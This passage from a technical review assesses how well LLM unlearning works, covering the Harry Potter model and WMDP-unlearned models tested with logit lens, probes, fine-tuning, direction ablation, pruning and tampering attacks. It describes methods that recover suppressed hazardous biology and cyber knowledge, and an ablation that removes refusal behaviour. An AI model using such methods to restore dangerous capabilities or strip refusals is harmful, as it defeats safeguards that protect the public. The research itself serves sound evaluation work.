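The case for WHP's success rested largely on a score called Familiarity. Eldan and Russinovich drew 300 passages at random from the books and had GPT-4 write an unfinished prompt based on each. The model under test continues the prompt, and GPT-4 grades the continuation from 0 to 3. The top grade means that the continuation contains a name or detail unique to Harry Potter that was not in the prompt. A 2 means that it brings in typical themes, such as wizards, without a hint from the prompt. A 1 is for what may be a lucky guess. If $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of continuations with grades 3 and 2, and $N$ is the total, then

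$$\text{Familiarity} = \frac{n_3 + 0.2\,n_2}{N}.$$

Lynch and colleagues measured a score of 0.09 for WHP. A model would get this score if, for example, eight of 100 continuations were rated 3 and five were rated 2. WHP's score was 77% lower than that of the original Llama-2, which must therefore have scored about 0.39.

The Familiarity score measures how readily a model uses the vocabulary of the books, and hardly depends on whether what it writes is true. In one prompt, Ron miscasts a spell and the model has to continue the story. The original model wrote that Hermione shrank, and WHP wrote that a portal opened in the living room. Neither continuation is factually right or wrong. A model could get the top grade by putting Dumbledore in a scene where he doesn't belong. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the score makes WHP's unlearning look more thorough than it is, because WHP was trained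 to avoid these names.

The grading is unreliable too. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4's grades while tuning their method but found them inaccurate, so they inspected the final model's continuations by hand. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) gave the same grading instructions to a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and checked its grades on 50 questions. Only 28% of the answers it flagged revealed knowledge of the books. If GPT-4 made similar mistakes, some of WHP's remaining 0.09 may come from false positives.

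Familiarity scores also vary between papers. The original Llama-2 scored 0.290 in Eldan and Russinovich's tests, about 0.39 in Lynch and colleagues' and 0.533 in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), a paper by an overlapping team. The reported drops after unlearning were 98%, 77% and 92%, respectively. Familiarity scores are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within the same paper.

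### Languages, prompts and context

Lynch and colleagues first tried to raise WHP's Familiarity without changing the model. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian lowered the scores of both WHP and the original model, and WHP still scored lower than the original. Two prompts that urged the model to remember the books, one of them with a story about a grandmother who used to read them aloud, raised WHP's score modestly. Putting the opening lines of the first novel or a summary of the series in front of each prompt also raised it.

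The July 2024 paper on latent adversarial training repeated most of these tests. The table gives its Familiarity scores for the original model and for models unlearned with Eldan and Russinovich's method, along with the drops calculated from those scores.

| Condition | Original | Unlearned | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.533 | 0.044 | 92% |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 94% |
| Urging to remember | 0.463 | 0.059 | 87% |
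| Summary of the series first | 0.575 | 0.071 | 88% |
| Opening lines of the first novel first | 0.705 | 0.037 | 95% |

These results are more favourable to the unlearning. The original model scored higher in Spanish than in English, so a poor command of Spanish in Llama-2 can't explain the unlearned models' low score in that language. The opening lines did not help the unlearned models. Urging narrowed the gap partly because it lowered the original model's score.

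Even the small gain from the summary is doubtful. The summaries name Hermione, Hogwarts and Voldemort, and a model that copied one of these names into its continuation could score a 3 unless the judge treated the summary as part of the prompt. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but almost any name from the books can count as an answer under this score.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) later also found that translation recovers little, using a different test bed. It tested models unlearned with four methods on TOFU questions translated into seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 answers overlapped enough with the truth to count as leaks. None of the 33 was in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The low rate is evidence of forgetting only in languages in which the original model can answer the questions.

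Prompts can extract more information than these first attempts suggest. To and Le found that a Llama 3.1 model unlearned with the WHP method gave correct Harry Potter details on 23% of ordinary prompts and 67% of prompts designed to draw them out.

Two of the eight tests assess the quality of the unlearning rather than look for hidden knowledge. In one, Lynch and colleagues told the original Llama-2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. Its Familiarity fell, but not to WHP's level, so the fine-tuning had achieved more than the instruction did. In the other, they measured Familiarity with five related subjects, using 45 to 50 prompts for each. WHP scored lower than the original on four, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. WHP may have learned to avoid distinctive names in general, although with so few prompts per subject, some of the drops may be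 due to chance.

### Fine-tuning on the novels

For the fine-tuning test, Lynch and colleagues trained both WHP and the original Llama-2 on five-sentence excerpts from the first three novels. One training set had 800 sentences, about 1% of the whole series, and the other had 8,000, about 10%. They then measured Familiarity again.

After training on 8,000 sentences, WHP nearly matched the score of about 0.39 that the original model had as Meta released it. The usual formula would put the recovered share at nearly 100%. But training on the same excerpts also raised the original model's score, and WHP did not reach that higher score in either experiment. Comparing the two models after the same training is fairer because it accounts for what any model would learn from the excerpts, though it can't separate that from knowledge WHP had retained.

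Hu and colleagues criticised this experiment for reteaching, with the prompt "Harry Potter's friends are" as their example. Yoon and colleagues class it among the early tests that trained on the forget data. Lynch and colleagues point out that the scoring prompts require knowledge of the entire series, but this defence is weaker because the prompts don't each have a particular right answer. A continuation of a scene from the seventh book can get a 3 by mentioning Hagrid, who appears in the first. A model that had never seen the novels would probably also gain a good deal of Familiarity from training on 8,000 sentences full of such names.

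The test therefore shows that WHP readily uses the vocabulary of the books again after training on them, which is weak evidence that it had kept the facts. Hu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence that this unlearning method suppresses knowledge, because the name Hermione returned although the training text never contained it.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects to all fine-tuning tests, arguing that fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a new model. Its own method changes only the prompt, emphasising the words from which the model might recover a fact. This recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as a method that sampled answers at random. The objection is sound when a test is meant to measure what customers can get out of a closed service, but not what the weights contain.

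### Trivia questions

The most damaging result for WHP came from 1,239 ordinary trivia questions about Harry Potter, which Lynch and colleagues compiled using GPT-4 and asked in two forms. In the short-answer form, the model writes a sentence and GPT-4 compares it with the correct answer. In the two-choice form, the model replies with A or B, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each question has an easy version, with an implausible wrong option, and a hard version, with a wrong option that would fit the world of the books.

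On the two-choice questions, the gap between the models was much smaller than the 77% drop in Familiarity. On the short-answer questions, WHP scored about two percentage points higher than the original model. With this many questions, that difference could be chance, so it isn't evidence that unlearning improved the model's knowledge. But if WHP had lost its knowledge of the books, it should have scored far worse than the original.

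Lynch and colleagues suggest that the two-choice result arose because WHP was trained to avoid the books' vocabulary, which doesn't include the letters A and B. This can't explain the short answers, since naming Harry's owl requires the word "Hedwig". Their broader point, that the training covered story-like text and not question answering, fits both results. WHP apparently learned not to mention Hogwarts in the middle of a story, but this didn't carry over to answering questions.

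There were signs from the start that WHP retained some knowledge of Harry Potter. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which appeared in the same month as WHP, tested the released model on 103 questions, selected from 1,000 because unlearning had changed the probabilities of their words only slightly. With 20 attempts at each question, WHP correctly named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog, and the spell that summons objects, Accio. Because the questions were selected and each was tried repeatedly, these successes don't show how often WHP would answer correctly. Some of the answers, such as a dragon guarding treasure, are also easy to guess, though "Aragog" is not.

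Some of the answers gave a correct fact but attributed it to the wrong source. WHP explained that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors but said it came from a series called "Magic for Good". Eldan and Russinovich had seen the same kind of error in their own tests, where WHP listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools but placed it in the "Harry Hex" series. They had found only a few such leaks and considered them similar to what one could learn from Wikipedia. The training was meant to break the link to "Harry Potter", and that link is gone in these answers, but the spell is still linked to doors and the school to magic.

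Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, got a similar answer from the released model in October 2026. They described a sport played on broomsticks, without naming the books, and asked what it was called. WHP replied "Quaffle" and attributed it to Terry Pratchett's *Discworld* novels. The sport is Quidditch, and the Quaffle is one of its balls. The answer would be wrong on a quiz and count as forgetting, but it would get the top grade for Familiarity, and so count as remembering, because the word is unique to Harry Potter.

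### Probes at every layer

Lynch and colleagues also trained linear probes on the two-choice questions, one per layer, for both WHP and the original model. The supervised probes learned from questions with known answers. The unsupervised probes used Contrast-Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022.

An unsupervised probe looks at each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and gives each version a probability of being true, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Training minimises

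$$\big(p_1 - (1 - p_2)\big)^2 + \min(p_1, p_2)^2,$$

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second term keeps the probe from calling both versions 50% likely. Nothing in the formula says which answer is correct. The finished probe may therefore give high values to false versions instead of true ones, and Lynch and colleagues used the known answers only to decide which way round to read it. Such a probe can hardly have learned the trivia from its training questions.

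| Probes | Questions | WHP's probes against the original's | Against the original model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Easy | About equal | Both clearly better |
| Supervised | Hard | Somewhat worse | Both better |
| Unsupervised | Easy | About equal at best, less stable across layers | Both better at some layers |
| Unsupervised | Hard | Unclear, with both inconsistent across layers | Barely as good as each model's own answers |

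On easy questions, both kinds of probe could find the correct answer in WHP as accurately as in the original model. At some layers, however, WHP's unsupervised probes did much worse than the model's own answers. Lynch and colleagues suggest that these probes may have found some other feature that fits the formula. Any property that only one version of a question has could fit it, such as whether the filled-in answer is a person's name. An unsupervised probe's failure at one layer is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is missing there.

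The equal scores on easy questions are limited evidence that WHP retained particular facts. If the wrong option is implausible, a probe may succeed using only general information about what belongs in a story about wizards, which a model could have without knowing the fact being tested. The hard questions largely remove this shortcut, and on them the supervised probes showed a small gap between the two models. Unlearning may therefore have removed some detailed knowledge or made it harder to read from the hidden states. However, WHP's supervised probes still beat the original model's own answers.

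Like Reisizadeh and colleagues, Lynch and colleagues did not test their probes on a model that had never seen the material.

### Why the tests can't be ranked

The probes and the trivia questions both detected knowledge that Familiarity had missed. The trivia questions needed only the model's ordinary output, so this result doesn't show the value of looking inside the model. WHP answered almost as many questions correctly as the original model, so its hidden states had to contain the answers in some form. The probes also found answers that WHP failed to give, but they found such answers in the original model too. Because this gap between probe and output existed before unlearning, it isn't evidence that unlearning suppressed anything.

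The results also cannot show whether probing or fine-tuning is more sensitive, because Lynch and colleagues scored fine-tuning by Familiarity and the probes by accuracy on two-choice questions. These scores cannot be converted into each other, and the "Quaffle" answer shows that they can disagree about the same reply.

Running both tests on the trivia questions would not have solved the problem, because WHP had lost so little there. Suppose the original model gets 70% of the two-choice questions right and WHP gets 68%. A probe that reaches 75% on WHP would have a recovered share of 350%, since the formula divides a gain of seven points by a loss of two. On the short-answer questions, WHP had lost nothing, so there was nothing to recover. Ranking the tests requires a task that the original model passes and the unlearned model fails. Familiarity is such a task, and an experimenter could use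 it to compare fine-tuning with a generative probe, but not with a linear probe, which produces no text for a judge to grade.

Such a comparison would still need a baseline model that was never trained on the books, which experimenters can make if they train their own models. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that stores its Harry Potter knowledge in a separate component, called a sink, which can be switched off. With the sink off, the model matched one retrained without the books on both of the paper's measures of forgetting. Given the opening sentence of the first novel, it continued with text about a city council meeting. Fine-tuning the retrained model on 8,000 sentences from the novels would show how much Familiarity a model can gain from those sentences alone.

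## Models unlearned on WMDP under five tests

The Harry Potter model had lost too little on any task that suits both a classifier and a fine-tuned model, but the losses on WMDP biology are large enough. The original Zephyr gets 64.4% of the questions right, and RMU, NPO and refusal training with DPO each lower that to between 27.9% and 29.9%. Łucki and colleagues ran reading, editing and fine-tuning tests on these three models and scored every test by the model's choice among the same four letters. They released the results in September 2024 and published them in a journal in 2025.

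The three models differ in scope as well as training loss. The RMU model has unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, while Łucki and colleagues trained separate NPO and DPO models for each subject. NPO on its own quickly ruined Zephyr, so they added a loss on retained questions and ordinary assistant conversations. Even so, the biology version of NPO lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, and DPO lowered it to 49.7%, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

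The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in percent, with the recovered share calculated from it in brackets.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| Direction ablation at every layer | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
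| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |

Prompts optimised to undo the suppression, the fifth test, raised the scores by 16.5 to 24 points.

For RMU, the lens recovered almost nothing and ablation recovered everything. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, or roughly 4% of the drop RMU caused, so chance can't explain the difference, and the extra 1% after ablation is within the error. The tests also rank the methods differently. The lens ranks RMU as the most thorough of the three and DPO as the least, while fine-tuning and ablation both rank RMU as the least thorough.

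### What the lens could have found

Łucki and colleagues applied the lens after each of Zephyr's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. It recovered correct answers from layer 19 onward in the original model, but its accuracy stayed close to chance at every layer of the RMU model. The low scores before layer 19 are not evidence of unlearning, because the lens can't recover the answers there in the original model either. The remaining 13 layers are informative, and all come well after layers 5 to 7, the only ones that RMU retrained.

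The 6% in the table is probably not recovered knowledge. Picking the best layer raised the RMU model's score by 1.9 points over its ordinary output, but it also raised the original model's score by 1.8 points, from 64.4% to 66.2%. The prompts also differed slightly, because Łucki and colleagues added a line to the lens prompt telling the model to answer with a letter. The lens at the last layer is the same as the model's output, so with identical prompts the best layer could not score below the output. Yet for NPO in cybersecurity, the best layer scored 29.6% and the ordinary output 32.7%. The added line is the likely cause, so gaps of about three points between lens and output are not evidence of hidden knowledge.

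The paper is inconsistent about the DPO model's accuracy under the lens, which is 56% in the text but 48.2% in the main table. A repeat with a different prompt format gave 50.7%. An accuracy of 48.2% corresponds to a recovered share of 56%, so the text may have reported the share as an accuracy. The appendix also lists 56.1% for DPO, but for direction ablation. The table is the safer source, and the DPO model is the easiest of the three to read with the lens whichever figure is used.

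DPO suppresses knowledge by design, and the lens recovered more than half of what it suppressed, so the lens can detect suppressed answers to these questions. But it missed nearly all of what RMU had suppressed. A reading test validated on a model trained to refuse may therefore not work on a model unlearned in another way.

Linear probes did no better than the lens. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, trained them on the layers of an RMU version of Zephyr and, like Li and colleagues in 2024, recovered no meaningful information. They also varied the wording of the questions and compared the model's replies with its logits. From these three tests they concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly, the opposite of what Łucki and colleagues had concluded from ablation and fine-tuning.

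Jang and colleagues considered an outsider who sees only outputs and logits, and RMU did hold up against such a person in their tests. Their conclusion is wrong about the weights, however, since ablation brought the answers back without any training. Some of their own results also point to incomplete removal. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were a single letter, as the quiz requires, but about 40% of those were right.

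When they tested ELM, a method that trains a model to answer hazardous questions as a novice would, they found that probe results depended on the prompt. One way of altering the prompts raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, and the probes' accuracy rose with it. Probing only the standard prompts would have missed this knowledge. Other kinds of probes can also succeed where linear ones fail. The generative probes that Reisizadeh and colleagues trained in 2026 extracted biology content from RMU's hidden states, though the study had no never-trained baseline.

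### From five examples to a thousand

The fine-tuning row in the table comes from training on five examples from the forget set. In a stricter version, Łucki and colleagues used ten examples from the retain set, which does not overlap with the hazardous material. The RMU model rose to 61.6% (a recovered share of 92%), the NPO model to 52.7% (66%) and the DPO model to 57.0% (80%). With 1,000 retain examples, all three models recovered fully.

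The paper calls these examples unrelated, but "disjoint" would be a better word, since the retain set for biology is general biology. The paper also uses Wikipedia text, which has even less to do with WMDP.

Fine-tuning on ten retain examples recovered more from the NPO model than fine-tuning on five forget-set examples, although forget-set examples should be more effective. The 51% in the table therefore understates what fine-tuning can recover from NPO, and with so few examples, their number matters at least as much as their subject.

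RMU is also harder to compare with the other two methods than the table suggests, because Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text but the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions. This could have given those two models practice at answering such questions. That practice seems to have contributed little, since MMLU scores rose by only 0.9 to 1.5 points after training on the five examples, while biology scores rose by 18 to 33.

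The largest runs lack a control, because Łucki and colleagues do not report how the original Zephyr scores after the same training. Training on a thousand general biology questions might slightly improve any model's guesses about hazardous biology, though this is hardly a concern with ten examples.

Training on mathematics avoids the difficulty altogether. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* took six versions of Llama-3-8B that had unlearned WMDP biology with different methods, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The original model scores 73.2% on the biology questions. The table gives the results in percent.

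| Method | Biology before | Biology after | Recovered share | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92% | −3.3 |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61% | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48% | −1.8 |
| NPO-ILU, a variant of NPO | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37% | +2.4 |
| IDK-AP, trained to reply "I don't know" | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14% | −6.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59% | +29.8 |

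The figures for RMU and NPO are close to those for Zephyr, though they come from another model and from training on text unrelated to biology. The paper sets gradient difference aside as confounded because the MMLU score rose along with the biology score. That is right if the question is whether unlearning had targeted biology, since the gradient difference model had plainly lost nearly all its abilities. But arithmetic problems can't have taught it biology, so most of its 54.1% biology score must come from knowledge that was still in the weights after unlearning.

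### One direction or one per layer

Ablation recovered so much from RMU partly because Łucki and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer. Arditi and Chughtai's July 2024 note, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, had used a single direction for all layers. Łucki and colleagues reported 54.2% for that version and 64.7% for their own.

Deleting only the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7 was enough to recover all the knowledge, and deleting only the one at layer 7 gave a score of 56.7%, a recovered share of 78%. Deleting two more directions therefore recovered the part of the score that deleting a single direction had not, and that had looked like knowledge RMU had damaged more deeply. For the NPO and DPO models, editing any one layer raised the score to 38% at most, at layer 15, so the suppression is spread over many layers.

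These directions come from comparing the unlearned model with the original. That comparison can't supply the answers, but an outsider might not have the original model. Łucki and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the unlearned models, comparing each model's hidden states on hazardous questions with its hidden states on Wikipedia text or general quiz questions. The table gives biology accuracy in percent after each version of the test.

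| Source of the comparison | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| Unlearned model on Wikipedia text | 52.5 | 49.4 | 47.8 |
| Unlearned model on general quiz questions | 54.6 | 42.2 | 56.1 |

Without the original model, recovery on RMU fell by ten points or more, but the better of the two substitutes still recovered 72% of the missing score. On NPO, the Wikipedia comparison recovered more than the comparison with the original model. The 45% in the main table is therefore the result of one version of ablation, not the most that ablation can recover from NPO.

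The DPO figure for the original-model version is 50.7% in the main table and 56.1% in this one, which raises DPO's recovered share from 62% to 77%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The RMU and NPO figures in the two tables agree to within a point.

According to *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, ablation on Llama-3-8B recovered 57% of RMU's loss, 64% of NPO's and 19% of IDK-AP's, while random directions recovered nothing significant. NPO's recovery was higher than RMU's, the reverse of the order on Zephyr, although this ablation used one direction at a time and the best of several settings. That made it closer to Arditi and Chughtai's version.

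The same experiments bear on a broader claim by Łucki and colleagues that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. Earlier research had found that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In the ILU-RMU model, deleting this refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero, but the biology score did not change, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than 1.4 points. An edit or brief training can undo both refusal and unlearning, but the two need not work by the same mechanism.

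### Pruning

For the pruning test, Łucki and colleagues used MMLU questions as the ordinary text. They deleted only 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. They mistakenly write that every test except fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged, though an appendix correctly lists pruning as a change to the weights. The mistake does not weaken the result.

Pruning recovered less knowledge than ablation did from the RMU and NPO models, and about the same amount from the DPO model. The deletions had little effect on the models' general ability. MMLU scores fell by 0.6 points for RMU and 2.1 for NPO, and rose by 0.7 for DPO.

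### Another prompt format and another subject

Chat models normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The biology results so far come from prompts without it. Łucki and colleagues first trained the DPO model only on prompts in the template. Its biology score was 28.7% with the template and 46.8% without, so leaving out the template undid a good part of the suppression. They trained their final DPO and NPO models with the template in half of the examples.

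Repeating the biology tests with the template did not change the main pattern. For RMU, the recovered share was 0% with the lens, 90% with fine-tuning, 98% with ablation and 65% with pruning. But NPO's share under the lens fell from 26% to 7%, so the lens's apparent advantage on NPO over RMU depends largely on the template. A variant of ablation was even more sensitive to the template. Łucki and colleagues deleted the direction along which the RMU model's hidden states vary most, which gave 53.7% with the template and 34.1% without.

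In cybersecurity, where the original Zephyr scores only 42.6%, the results are noisier.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 30.0 (15%) | 29.6 (−31%) | 39.2 (63%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 41.7 (94%) | 40.0 (74%) | 40.0 (71%) |
| Direction ablation at every layer | 41.6 (93%) | 23.4 (−94%) | 36.9 (37%) |
| Pruning | 41.8 (95%) | 33.1 (4%) | 33.6 (1%) |

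A standard error of about one point is 7% of the score RMU lost and 10% of the score NPO lost. The RMU results are clear despite this error, and they match those for biology. The lens recovered little of the lost score, and the other tests recovered nearly all of it. Fine-tuning is the only test that recovered most of the loss in all three models. Pruning, which had raised every biology score by at least ten points, recovered nothing for NPO or DPO here.

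The negative share for NPO after ablation is a failure of the test. Deleting a direction at every layer destroyed the model's general ability, and MMLU fell to 25.6%, which is chance level. When Łucki and colleagues deleted only one direction, at layer 15, MMLU stayed at 55.4% and cybersecurity accuracy rose to 35.0%, a recovered share of 23%.

### Whether NPO removed anything

Łucki and colleagues say that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning". Fine-tuning, ablation and pruning recovered less biology knowledge from the NPO model than from the RMU or DPO models. The comparison with DPO is informative because the two models learned from much the same questions. The DPO model also lost more on MMLU, so general damage alone doesn't explain why less knowledge was recovered from the NPO model.

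Their other results count against the claim. Fine-tuning on a thousand retain examples fully restored the NPO model's performance, which is hard to reconcile with the knowledge having been removed. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning recovered slightly more from the NPO model than from the DPO model. Ablation lowered the biology model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so damage from the edit may explain some of the shortfall in recovery.

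A larger comparison suggests that what looks like thorough forgetting may be damage to the model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B on WMDP biology and tested the models with both written and multiple-choice answers. A separate model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. For the original model, 70% did, compared with 24% after DPO, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. By this measure NPO caused far more forgetting than RMU, but the text it produced was often malformed, in one case a single meaningless string repeated many times. In another comparison, the NPO model scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU model scored 60%.

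The logits support the same conclusion. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had reduced the logits of all four answer letters to similarly low values, whereas RMU had mostly changed their order. When the four logits are nearly equal, the model is close to guessing regardless of what it knows, and a small shift could make the correct letter rank first again.

Whether NPO or RMU resists fine-tuning better depends on the training text. Fan and colleagues recovered less from NPO than from RMU after training on part of the forget set, but more from NPO on the multiple-choice questions after training on arithmetic, film reviews and sentence comparison. The arithmetic results in *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* contradict this second finding, with 92% for RMU and 48% for NPO. Both studies used Llama-3-8B, but their RMU models came from different developers, so two training runs of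 the same method may differ as much as the two methods do.

### Letters and written answers

Almost all of these scores come from multiple-choice questions, and a model can choose the right letter without being able to write a useful answer. With the optimised prompts, Łucki and colleagues often got text from the RMU model that was fluent and confident but incorrect. Across 24 such prompts, those with the highest multiple-choice scores did not produce the most natural text.

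In the Llama experiments, sound reasoning accompanied only 40% of the answers that ablation changed in the RMU model. The proper baseline is the set of questions that this model had answered correctly all along, for which *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports sound reasoning in 63% of cases. Reasoning was contradictory in 37% of cases in both groups, compared with about 7% for the original Llama. Much of the incoherence is therefore present in the unlearned model even without any recovery.

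A recovered model's poor written answers matter a great deal for judging whether it is dangerous, but less for judging whether the knowledge was removed. A letter score can rise from 30% to 65% on a thousand questions only if the model has information about the answers. Fano's inequality gives a rough lower bound on how much. If the four letters are equally likely, 64.7% accuracy requires at least 0.50 bits per question, while the lens's 31.8% requires only 0.02. Some of that information comes from general biology and hints in the options, but the original model also relies on these to reach 64.4%.

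RMU also degrades the model's writing on subjects it was not meant to remove. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, misspelled "sanitizer", and within a few lines produced fragments and numbered nonsense. They traced this to individual tokens associated with the hazardous subject. Once one appears in a text, the hidden states of all later tokens become nearly alike at layer 7, and the model's reply then adds more such tokens.

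*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured the extent of this damage on Llama-3.1-8B with perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a model. RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on the forget set and by about 100 on related text that the model should have kept, but did not change it on Wikipedia text. Such damage hardly shows up on MMLU, where RMU lowered Zephyr's score by only one point.

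## Whether internal measures predict recovery by fine-tuning

Łucki and colleagues tested three unlearned models, which is too few to tell whether one test predicts the result of another. With dozens of models, researchers can calculate how closely the tests agree. They can also check whether a score computed from a model's internals, without any training, predicts how much knowledge fine-tuning will bring back. Such a score would be useful because computing it can't reteach the model anything.

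### Eleven tests on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the largest comparison. They used eight methods to remove WMDP biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and for each method saved eight versions of the model as unlearning progressed. They also included one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65.

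They then ran eleven tests on every model. Five changed only the prompt, adding words meant to bring back the answers to all the questions at once. The other six tampered with the model itself. One added an optimised vector to the prompt's embeddings, and another did the same to the hidden states at one layer. A third pruned the least important weights, without targeting biology. The last three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. One of the biology tests trained only an adapter, and the other trained all the weights.

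The table shows results for six of the eight methods, using the version of each model with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. Biology scores are in percent, and the recovered share, calculated from them, is in brackets. The last column is a 0-to-1 rating of the model's replies to open questions, before any test.

| Model | Biology score | After best prompt test | After best tampering test | Quality of replies |
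|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 (4%) | 67 (93%) | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 (18%) | 57 (70%) | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 (2%) | 65 (88%) | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 (30%) | 71 (102%) | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 (5%) | 66 (91%) | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 (2%) | 36 (19%) | 0.12 |

RepNoise makes the hidden states on hazardous text resemble random noise, and representation rerouting makes them perpendicular to those of the original model. TAR trains the model to withstand fine-tuning, but in this comparison it left the model barely able to write.

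Prompts recovered almost nothing of what RepNoise and representation rerouting had suppressed, while tampering recovered about nine tenths of it. The prompt results also poorly predicted how the methods ranked under tampering. For example, RMU showed the second-largest recovery under prompts, after ELM, but the second-smallest under tampering, after TAR.

Fine-tuning on biology papers was especially effective. Che and colleagues write that it undoes unlearning within 16 training steps, although their appendix lists four runs of 25 to 50 steps. A single step on papers from the retain set raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, though that step can hardly have taught the models the answers. The score of the original model, which serves as a control, rose by only one point after the best tampering test, so practice with the subject or the format explains very little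 of the recovery.

### How closely the tests agree

Che and colleagues examined how the tests relate to each other by making a table of score gains, with one row per model and one column per test. They used principal component analysis to find a few combinations of columns that account for most of the variation. Three combinations accounted for 89% of it, so the eleven tests overlap a good deal, but no single test can replace the rest.

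The first combination separates the two fine-tuning tests on biology papers from all the others. The correlations show a similar division. Across the 65 models, correlations between any two prompt tests ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering tests generally correlated more weakly, both with the prompt tests and with each other. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia behaved much like the simpler prompt tests, so neither is a good substitute for fine-tuning on biology papers.

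The two fine-tuning tests on biology papers, one training an adapter and the other training all the weights, agreed less with each other than the prompt tests did with the hidden-state test. If the two fine-tuning tests rank the models differently, no single internal score can predict both rankings well.

Two features of the analysis make these figures hard to interpret. Che and colleagues apparently did not put the tests on a common scale before looking for combinations. Tests with large gains therefore count for more, which may partly explain why fine-tuning looks different from the other tests. The 65 models are also not independent, because most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. An early version has lost little knowledge, so no test can recover much from it, while a late version has more to recover. This alone would make the tests seem to agree. Che and colleagues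 reduced the problem by giving less weight to models with poor unlearning, but didn't express the gains as shares of what each model had lost.

The study aimed to predict the effect of prompts that nobody has tried. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two fine-tuning tests on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best prompt test. For 60 models, it recovered at least as much as a secret prompt test from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover. Adding tampering tests to a statistical model also improved its predictions of the strongest prompt result, but did not consistently improve predictions of the average result. With four tests, the correlation for the strongest result rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

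These results do not show whether reading hidden states predicts recovery by fine-tuning, because all eleven tests change the prompt or the model and then score its answers. None is a linear probe or a logit lens. The better reasons for wanting an internal score are that fine-tuning can reteach facts and that its results depend on the training text and settings. Saving compute is a weaker reason. Che and colleagues count at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes for a fine-tuning test, compared with 600 of each for optimising the hidden-state vector and thousands of forward passes for some prompt searches. Fine-tuning still takes less compute than these even if the longer runs in their appendix raise its count to 50.

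### A score based on the weights' sensitivity

In September 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou compared an internal score with fine-tuning directly. The score is part of their TRIAGE framework and measures how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the weights. If someone changes one weight very slightly, the model's loss on a text goes up or down a little, and the gradient gives the rate of this change. The sensitivity $F_i$ of weight $i$ is the square of this rate, averaged over the texts $x$ in a collection $C$:

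$$F_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

With $\theta$ for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the weights after unlearning, the change score is

$$\frac{\lVert F(\theta) - F(\theta') \rVert}{\lVert F(\theta) \rVert} \times 100\%.$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, with sensitivities 3 and 4, and unlearning changes the sensitivities to 3 and 2. The distance between the two pairs is 2 and the length of the original pair is 5, so the change score is 2/5, or 40%.

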